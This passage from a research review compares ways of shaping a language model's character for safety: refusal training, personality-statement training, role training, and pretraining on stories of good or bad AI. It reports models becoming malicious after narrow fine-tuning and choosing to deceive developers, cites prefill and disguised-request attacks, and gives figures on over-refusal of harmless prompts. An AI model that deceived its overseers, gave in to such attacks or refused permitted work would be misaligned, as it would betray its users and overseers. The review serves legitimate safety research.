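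The model without refusal training was still mostly benign on these questions, and refusal training did not stop the ordinary model from turning malicious. This is hard to explain if good behavior in general depends on learned refusals. But most of the test questions concerned opinions, advice and power, and few were requests that a chat model would normally refuse. A helpful-only model is designed to comply with dangerous requests, so it is unsafe with them however pleasant it is otherwise.

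In reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewarding incorrect answers made a helpful-only o3-mini substantially more misaligned than it made the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behavior matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from replies it writes itself. If it seldom writes malicious replies, there are few for training to reward.

The misalignment was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it in a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code. A similar amount of good health advice worked nearly as well, but this model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training can therefore restore a model's general character without fully removing a narrow habit, so a model can seem well-behaved in conversation and still have a specific fault.

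### Personality statements without harmful requests

Training a model to have a better character might also make it refuse more reliably. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, tried to improve safety by training a model on only 66 statements from personality questionnaires. The statements describe undesirable traits, such as "I insult people", and the model learns to reply that it disagrees. None of the statements mentions a dangerous request.

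They combined this with latent adversarial training, which makes a behavior hold even when something disturbs the model's activations. For each statement x, the method searches for the disturbance δ, up to a maximum size ε, that does most to make the model agree. It then adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives the right reply y anyway:

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} −log p_θ(y | f(x) + δ)

Here f(x) is the model's activations on the statement. Suppose the model gives the right reply a probability of 0.95 normally and 0.30 under the worst disturbance. The loss is then 0.05 normally but 1.20 under the disturbance, so the model still has a lot to learn.

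In Qwen3 8B, this reduced the success of direct harmful requests and five kinds of attack to nearly zero, and scores on general tests hardly changed. In Mistral 7B, which had much weaker safety training, harmful answers to direct requests fell from 79% to 33%. Across the direct requests and the five attacks, the average reduction was 82%.

The training instructions ended with a sentence that let the model decline any question that conflicted with its values and gave it a stock refusal. To test whether this sentence caused the improvement, Merzouk and colleagues trained Qwen again without it. Only 4% of direct harmful requests succeeded, so the sentence was not the main cause.

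It is less certain that the improvement came from a better character. In another version, Merzouk and colleagues reversed the labels, teaching the model to agree that it insults people and deny that it loves to help others. If character were responsible, this should have made the model less safe. Instead, the success rate of direct harmful requests eventually fell to 5% or less. The same happened with shuffled labels and with statements about irrelevant traits such as artistic taste. The models trained in these ways all lost much more general ability than the main one, and a badly damaged model may be unable to give a useful answer to a harmful request.

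"I do not agree with this statement" somewhat resembles a refusal, so repeating it under pressure could strengthen a general tendency to say no. After training on the personality statements, Qwen refused 66% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 53%. Latent adversarial training on nearly 5,000 harmful requests raised this to 99%, a much larger increase. But some of the benefit of the personality statements may come from a greater reluctance to answer, and Merzouk and colleagues have not yet compared the direction for disagreeing with the refusal direction.

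### Training in a kind and honest role

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*. They had a large model, Qwen3-Max, invent a person who is kind, honest, polite and competent at most tasks. The same model then answered questions about personality and values as this person. The questions were posed both as questionnaire items and as everyday situations, such as attending a neighborhood event without knowing anyone there. The model also declined 240 harmful requests in character. Smaller models then trained on the answers without seeing the description of the role.

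For comparison, Pang and colleagues trained other copies on ordinary conversations and standard refusals of the same 240 requests. The two datasets were almost exactly the same length. The table lists the refusal-training results before the role-training results. The unfamiliar requests come from AdvBench, which does not overlap with the training data. The prefill column averages results over three sets of harmful requests, with the start of a compliant answer already written for the model.

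| Starting model | Harmful answers to unfamiliar requests | Harmful answers after a compliant prefill | Harmless XSTest questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, base | 3.3% / 0.8% | 41.3% / 19.6% | 24.0% / 35.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 16.7% / 2.3% | 65.1% / 23.3% | 24.4% / 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 5.2% / 0.6% | 42.6% / 16.5% | 30.0% / 54.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, chat | 0.8% / 0.0% | 17.2% / 28.6% | 26.4% / 42.8% |
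| Qwen3 4B, chat | 0.0% / 0.0% | 6.7% / 1.9% | 56.8% / 66.4% |

In the base models, role training produced fewer harmful answers and fewer refusals of harmless questions. It also improved results after a prefill, when the model could no longer rely on a standard opening. Average scores on nine general tests after role training were within about half a point of those after refusal training.

Role training had mixed results in chat models. It made the chat version of Qwen 2.5 3B more vulnerable to prefills, which had drawn harmful answers 22.5% of the time before the training. Pang and colleagues suggest that the new role competes with a character the model already has. In Qwen3 4B, role training worked better than refusal training against prefills but worse against disguised requests.

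The comparison does not isolate the effect of the role, because the refusals also differed in wording. The refusals written in character appealed to principles such as empathy and human dignity, while many of the others were generic. Kim and Kim found that giving reasons and varying the opening reduces unnecessary refusals even without a new character.

Across the standard tests of harmful and disguised requests, base Qwen 2.5 3B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time when the everyday situations were removed from its training data and 14.4% when they were included. This is another reason for caution, because more examples of the role should have helped if it accounted for most of the safety. The smaller proportion of refusals in the data probably explains the increase, since refusal training showed almost the same increase when Pang and colleagues added more ordinary conversations. Llama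 3.1 8B provides better evidence for the role, because including the situations reduced its harmful answers after a prefill from 26.6% to 16.5%.

### Accounts of good and bad AI

Developers can also shape the Assistant before post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. For some models, they added documents in which AI systems made either good or bad decisions in high-stakes situations. When these documents appeared throughout base training, they made up about 1% of the text. For another model, they removed most discussion of AI from the training text.

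Each test question gave the models two possible actions, one of which, such as deceiving its developers, would serve an AI's own interests at people's expense. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. "Late" means the added text came only in the final 1% of base training.

| Text about AI in base training | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
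|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Bad AI added late | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good AI added late | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI, and the benefit lasted through post-training. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents for each scenario in these questions, so the models may have partly memorized what to do. But good examples still reduced bad choices in the base model from 40% to 6% on other questions that had no matching documents.

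When bad examples appeared throughout base training, the finished model chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to train away from bad behavior if it has learned to represent that behavior clearly.

These results support the idea that a model learns how the Assistant behaves partly from accounts of AI. The change didn't amount to a new personality, though, since scores for traits such as extraversion and agreeableness hardly moved. The questions also concerned an AI's own conduct, and a model that would never deceive its developers might still help a user make a weapon.

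Tice and colleagues also tried to attach good behavior to a character other than an AI assistant. They wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a special token, then told the model that it was this being. This model chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. Safe behavior may be trainable in more than one character, but the evidence is weak because this model's training text also left out most discussion of AI, which reduces bad choices by itself.

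### Different characters, similar refusals

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, changed the Assistant's character but left its refusals largely alone. They gave three chat models eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements and had a larger model reply in character. They then used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer these replies to its own. Finally, they had the model write about itself and talk with a copy of itself, and trained it on the resulting text.

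When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama 3.1 8B answered, "I can't help with that." The sarcastic version mocked the user's ambitions and mentioned legal supplements, while the caring version gently suggested healthier approaches. None of the example answers in Maiya and colleagues' paper told the user where to buy steroids. Evidently the Assistant can change its tone a great deal and still not comply, which is consistent with all three accounts. But this is one question to one model, so it can't show how reliable the result is, and these characters had no particular reason to help. Counting the malicious character's refusals would better test whether refusal depends on good values.

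Maiya and colleagues told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. The trained characters generally survived this instruction better than characters created by a system prompt, and they also usually persisted when the original model had written the previous reply. The training had changed the default speaker, so telling a model to stop acting no longer brought back the old Assistant.

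The models mostly kept their general ability. In Llama, the loving character lowered the score on a broad knowledge test from 67% to 65%, and the malicious one lowered it to 54%. Part of that larger drop was deliberate, because the malicious character was supposed to give subtly wrong answers. Qwen's score on a test of truthfulness fell by about seven points even with either of the two benevolent characters tested.

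### One safe character or safety in every voice

Marks and colleagues favor working on the Assistant's character because developers can reason about a character in human terms, give it good role models and watch for bad traits in the activations. They consider new role models especially important for traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off. The side effects so far are modest. Adding good accounts of AI to the training data lowered average test scores by 2 to 4 points, and role training caused fewer unnecessary refusals than standard refusal training. Activation capping, which keeps a model near the Assistant, also reduced harmful answers without lowering test scores.

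Making safety depend so much on one character is risky, because a few thousand pieces of bad advice can corrupt that character in every subject. Tice and colleagues found that positive accounts of AI in pretraining gave no protection against this. The damage can extend beyond the Assistant's own replies, since similar fine-tuning weakened or reversed the coin-flip bias in the user's turn. Repair takes few examples, but someone has to notice the problem first. Monitoring the toxic persona feature might help, because it became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the models gave any misaligned answers.

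Fewer experiments have trained a model to be safe whichever character it speaks as, which would avoid the dependence on speaking as an assistant. Latent adversarial training on harmful requests comes close, because it teaches a model to refuse even when its internal state has been pushed towards complying. But such a broad rule can also block harmless requests. A model trained this way refused 99% of harmless but alarming prompts, although that figure comes from the developers of a competing method. The rule could also spoil fiction, where a villain has to be able to threaten people.

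Training models to follow rules about content is more promising than training them to refuse more readily. Safe-completion training already rewards replies based on their content, and developers could apply the same standard to text in other voices. They can also remove dangerous technical material from the base training data. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained this way lacked knowledge of the chosen topics. Such a model can't explain the missing material in any character, but it also can't provide it to researchers who have a legitimate need for it.

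The two approaches suit different risks. Most sensitive requests require judgment about context, and training a character seems to preserve that judgment better than training on stock refusals. A small amount of extremely dangerous material requires little judgment, so restricting it in every voice should cause few unnecessary refusals. The evidence for this division is indirect, because these studies tested their models mainly as assistants. Researchers could make a direct comparison by having both of Pang and colleagues' paired models continue the same harmful and harmless passages as the user, a stranger and the Assistant.
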